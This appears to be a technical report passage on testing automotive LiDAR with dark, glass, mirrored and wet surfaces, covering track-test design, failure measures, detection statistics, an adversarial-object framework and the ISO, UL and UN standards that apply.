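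Possenti and colleagues list multipath reflections, the cause of mirror phantoms, only as a radar fault. A tester using their list would therefore check for missing LiDAR points but not for a reflected car. To simulate a reflected car in the LiDAR data, the tester would also need to add the same reflection to the camera image. Otherwise, a fusion system could reject the phantom by comparing the two sensors and pass the test, even though it might fail with a real mirror.

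The published examples are altered images and scans from the Boreas driving dataset. They illustrate the faults but do not measure how much any of them affects a detector or a car's braking.

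## Physical tests, pass criteria and standards

Only a physical test can confirm how a real surface, sensor and driving stack behave together. Most physical trials so far have used one sensor at one site and repeated each arrangement only a few times. Such trials can show that a failure happens, but not how often. A pass/fail test for a car needs more conditions and runs, with separate limits for missed obstacles and needless stops.

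### A closed-track test programme

A useful programme varies the six factors that mattered most in the earlier studies.

| Factor | Settings to test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Grey matt board, black board, clear pane, mirror | The grey board shows how the car handles an ordinary obstacle of the same size |
| Angle | Facing the sensor, then three increasing tilts | Glass and glossy paint return most light near the perpendicular |
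| Distance | Fixed steps when parked, the whole approach when moving | Dark objects return nothing beyond a certain distance |
| Water on the road | Dry, damp, standing water | Water removes road points and adds reflections |
| Speed | 10, 30 and 50 km/h | The stopping distance grows from 2 m to 23 m |
| Sensor | At least two models | One model can miss a cloth that another records |

Even without separate distance steps, these settings give 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 288 combinations. Thirty runs of each would make 8,640 runs, or 720 hours at five minutes per run. Testing in stages reduces the work:

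1. With the car parked, scan all 48 combinations of surface, angle and water at each distance with every sensor.
2. Have a person drive the car while the software runs but does not control it.
3. Let the software drive in the worst cases and in some randomly chosen ones, in case a failure appears only when the car reacts.

The third stage needs targets that give way on impact. A thin acrylic sheet in a light frame can stand in for glass because it reflects almost the same share of light. Testers should first measure each substitute at the laser's wavelength.

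Each material also needs two controls: an empty lane, and the same object under a matt cloth. Covering a mirror leaves its size and position unchanged, so any difference in the car's behaviour comes from the reflection. Testers should run the conditions in random order so that changing sunlight or a drying road does not favour one material.

Wet conditions are difficult to reproduce exactly. fka (2022), a German vehicle-engineering company, describes a truck that carries 6,000 litres of water and sprays up to 600 litres a minute, enough for ten minutes at that rate. Test vehicles with LiDAR approached the truck at 80 and 120 km/h in dry conditions, light spray and heavy spray. These runs test the effect of water in the air. A team could test the wet road separately by waiting for the spray to clear and measuring the depth of the water left on the surface.

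The effect of missing LiDAR points also depends on the traffic situation. In *Safety2Drive*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 70 simulated driving tests from existing standards and added sensor faults and attacks. When they removed patches of LiDAR points from objects, PointPillars' detection score fell from 0.905 to 0.316 in a scenario where another car cut in, but only from 0.909 to 0.907 in one where a car cut out of the lane. Track tests that use only stationary boards could therefore miss a large effect.

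### What to record in each run

In each run, testers should record the raw returns, the detector's output, the occupancy grid and the brake commands, all timestamped by the same clock. They also need the true positions of the car and the target. With these records, they can find where an error began.

| Raw returns | Detector | Occupancy grid | Car | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
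| None from the obstacle | No object | Free or unknown | Drives on | The surface or the sensor |
| Several from the obstacle | No object | Free | Drives on | A filter that removed real points, such as ground removal |
| Several from the obstacle | No object | Occupied | Stops | The detector, but the grid made up for it |
| Several from the obstacle | Object | Occupied | Drives on | Planning or vehicle control |
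| False points in a clear path | No object | Occupied | Stops | A phantom that reached the planner through the grid |

Recording only the car's movement would not distinguish an optical or filtering error from a planning error, because the car keeps driving in all three cases. These errors need different fixes. A more sensitive receiver could help detect a dark surface, but it would not fix a planner that does not respond to a detected object.

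"Raw" should mean every return the sensor reports, with its time and intensity, before the driving stack filters anything. Some sensors discard weak or isolated points internally, so testers should also record the sensor's settings and software version.

### The 2025 framework for adversarial objects

Published attacks are hard to compare because each team uses its own sensor, object and definition of success. Cheng and colleagues proposed a common framework that lets testers change the object's shape and position, the detector and the sensor model. A program adjusts the shape to lower the detector's score, within limits on size and smoothness, and other software calculates where the LiDAR's beams would hit the object.

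If p₀ is the detector's average precision without the object and pₐ its precision with it, the framework defines the attack's success rate as

(p₀ − pₐ) / p₀

The team used the KITTI recordings to design objects, then placed them on cars in four traffic scenarios in the CARLA simulator. The table shows PointPillars' average precision in scans without added noise. The last column is for one of the two optimised shapes they tested.

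| Scenario | No object | Plain sphere | Optimised object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Following a car, with an obstacle | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Following a car | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Overtaking to follow a car farther ahead | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

By the formula, the optimised object's success rate in the cut-in scenario was 41%, which again measures lost precision, not missed cars.

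The plain sphere is a valuable control because, without it, a reader might credit the whole loss of precision to optimising the shape. On a separate set of recordings from CARLA, optimisation brought no clear benefit against three of the five detectors. SECOND, for example, lost 47% of its precision to the plain sphere and 46% to the optimised objects.

Adding random noise to the four scenarios raised the score for ordinary cars in three of them, from 0.61 to 0.73 in the cut-in case, although noise should normally make detection harder. The noise-free scans may have differed too much from the real data used to train the detector, so some of the errors may come from the simulation itself.

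The team 3D-printed an object, put it on a small car and scanned it with a LiDAR on another car. They report that the attack transferred successfully from simulation, but they give no success rate, number of scans or result for a plain object of the same size. The test supports the claim that a simulated attack can work on a real sensor, but doesn't show how reliably.

Cheng and colleagues left physical tests out of their formal protocol because such tests are complex, expensive and not standardised. The framework therefore makes simulated attacks easier to compare, but it has not yet been used to compare several real LiDARs. Testers would also have to add measured reflectivity before using the framework for dark paint or glass.

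### Separate measures for separate errors

A single score can hide a dangerous trade-off, because a car that brakes for everything never misses an obstacle. A test should report at least four measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Missed detection rate | Share of runs with a real obstacle in which the software never reports it |
| False detection rate | Share of runs with a clear path in which the software reports an obstacle there |
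| Warning distance | Distance left when the software first reports a real obstacle and keeps reporting it |
| Unnecessary braking rate | Share of runs with a clear path in which the car brakes beyond a set limit |

The test plan must state in advance whether the path is clear. A mirror standing in the lane is an obstacle, even if the phantom object that the LiDAR detects behind it is not. A mirror beside the road leaves the path clear, and so does a thin sheet that the car can safely drive over.

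A pass criterion for warning distance should limit the share of late warnings, because many can come too late even when the average distance is sufficient. For example, a car at 50 km/h might need 23 m to stop after the first report of an obstacle. If its warning distances are normally distributed with a mean of 30 m and a standard deviation of 6 m, about 12% of the warnings come too late.

For unnecessary braking, the test should also record the strongest deceleration and the speed lost. A brief slowdown from 30 to 25 km/h and an emergency stop both count as one event, but they pose very different risks to a following car.

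### Why a frame rate is not a crash rate

Two detectors with the same per-frame miss rate can differ greatly in how often they miss an obstacle entirely. Suppose each misses an obstacle in 20% of frames, and a car has ten frames in which to notice it. A detector whose misses are independent from frame to frame will miss the obstacle in all ten about once in ten million approaches. A detector whose misses are concentrated in certain approaches, where it misses every frame, will miss the obstacle entirely in 20% of approaches.

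A mirror phantom can stop the car through the occupancy grid even if the detector seldom reports it, so a low rate of phantom detections per frame can hide a serious problem elsewhere in the stack.

Frames from the same run resemble each other, so they contain less information than their number suggests. If each run has m frames and the correlation between their results is r, then N frames are worth about

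N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten runs of 100 frames with a correlation of 0.9 are worth only about 11 independent observations, not 1,000.

A car's crash rate in traffic depends on its failure rate per test run, how often it meets the hazard, and how often a failure leads to a collision. If a car passes a mirror at a troublesome angle once every 10,000 km and brakes for it half the time, it will brake needlessly once every 20,000 km on average, and only some of those stops will lead to a collision.

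### The rule of three

If a system fails in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 30 test runs without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10% (9.5% by the exact formula). If one of the 30 runs fails, that upper limit rises to about 15%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

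The rule applies only to independent runs under the conditions tested. Thirty laps past a mirror left in place provide less evidence than 30 runs where the team sets up the mirror again each time. One clean run in each of 30 conditions puts an upper bound on the average failure rate across them, but the vehicle could still fail most of the time in one of those conditions.

A sensible pass criterion combines this limit with the separate measures. For example, a developer might require no late warnings in 300 runs with a real obstacle and no hard braking in 300 runs with a clear path. The acceptable rates depend on how common the hazard is and how severe a crash would be, so a developer cannot set them from the statistics alone.

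### Accidental and deliberate causes in the standards

A LiDAR may miss a black car even when it is working as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers such hazards. It guides manufacturers in finding the conditions that expose a sensor's weaknesses, setting acceptance criteria and checking known and unknown scenarios. Its scope does not name particular surfaces, but dark cars and wet roads are clear examples of such conditions for LiDAR.

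ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. According to ISO's project listing, the 2022 edition is still current, and the second edition, which has the same exclusion, reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026.

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), addresses deliberate attacks on vehicle electronics. It covers electronic systems, their components and their interfaces, but does not prescribe specific technology. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status*, expected work on a second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years, with no change in scope.

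Someone could use a roadside mirror to deceive a vehicle's LiDAR without sending a signal or altering any data. A manufacturer could therefore exclude the mirror from the analysis under one standard as a security matter, and from the analysis under the other as outside the vehicle's electronics. Testing the mirror once and using the results in both analyses would avoid this gap, since the optics are the same whoever put the mirror there.

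UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), or UL 4600, addresses both causes more directly. The standard, now in its third edition, comes from a US safety organisation and applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its scope includes misleading sensor data and both accidental and malicious physical acts, but it leaves most details of information security to other standards.

UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. A company may exclude a difficult condition from the vehicle's permitted operating area, but it must then argue that the exclusion is safe. UL gives the example of unforecast snow. By the same reasoning, a company that excludes flooded roads must still explain what its vehicle does when a water main bursts. The standard does not specify how much risk society should accept, so it sets no failure rate for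 the track tests.

### Standards for LiDAR tests

The draft standard ISO/DIS 13228, *Road vehicles — Test method for automotive lidar* (2026), specifies tests for the sensor alone. Its range test uses a matt board of 10% reflectivity that faces the sensor squarely. Testers may add other targets if they document them, but the draft does not require a range test with a darker surface, a tilted one, clear glass or a mirror. The recommended targets include a board with one half at 3% reflectivity, but it is used to measure angular resolution.

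The draft also leaves the tester to choose and document the required probability of detection, which affects the rated range. With the detection threshold at five times the noise, as in Guo's example, a sensor rated at 100 m for a 50% probability of detection would be rated at only about 89 m for 90%. Two sensors with the same rated range may therefore perform differently if their tests used different probabilities.

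The draft defines ghost points as stable false points and tests for them with a highly reflective board that sends light back to the sensor. The test explicitly excludes reflections from mirrored surfaces and reflective roads, and points from rain and spray. It therefore detects internal sensor errors but not phantoms like those in the mirror trials.

The test's false positive ratio can also understate the danger of a phantom. It divides the number of false points by all the points the sensor could record in a frame. In the mirror recordings with six tiles at 30 degrees, the phantom averaged 250 points in scans of roughly 100,000, a ratio of about 0.25%. Those points formed a cluster that looked like an obstacle, whereas the same number scattered across the scan might have had no effect.

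The draft does not cover functional safety or cybersecurity tests. Voting on it closed on 2 June 2026, according to ISO's project listing, but it is not yet a published standard.

China's national standard GB/T 45500-2025, *Automotive lidar performance requirements and test methods* (SAMR and SAC, 2025), has been in force since 25 April 2025. It includes performance requirements and an annex on diffuse reflectors. It defines reflectivity only for diffuse reflectors, so the definition does not describe how a mirror or a clear pane behaves.

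Standards for sensors in other fields show that material tests are practical. An IEC (2023) specification for sensors that protect people around machinery covers how reflectivity varies with material and clothing.

### The UN rules

The UN adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). *ADS* (2026), the proposal from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and road tests. It also requires monitoring after vehicles enter service.

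The related UN Regulation No. 185 covers the approval of individual vehicle types. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and gave countries six months from notification to object, so its adoption was not yet final as of early December.

Under the global rules, manufacturers describe where and in what conditions the vehicle may drive, including weather and lighting, and provide evidence that it is safe there. The rules do not set a single performance threshold (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

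*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells testing software, notes that Regulation No. 185 requires a method for choosing scenarios that cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. It distinguishes normal driving, critical situations that need prompt action, and system failures. A black obstacle ahead would be a critical situation even though no component has failed. Wet roads, dark cars and shop windows are all reasonably foreseeable in a city, so a manufacturer would struggle to justify a test plan that omitted them. This is an inference from the general requirement, as these summaries do not mention tests with specific materials.

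### What companies publish

LiDAR makers and car companies have helped develop the ISO test method. Driving Vision News reports that the Chinese manufacturer Hesai led the early working group, with the French supplier Valeo as deputy. Members included Bosch, Denso, Nissan, Renault, Sony and ZF. Hesai expects the standard to help buyers compare sensors, according to Automotive Testing Technology International.

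No robotaxi or LiDAR company appears to have published track results that cover dark, transparent, mirrored and wet surfaces and include both misses and false stops, though companies may run such tests privately. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that the new global rules require manufacturers to provide structured safety evidence and store driving data, but evidence given to a regulator does not automatically become public.
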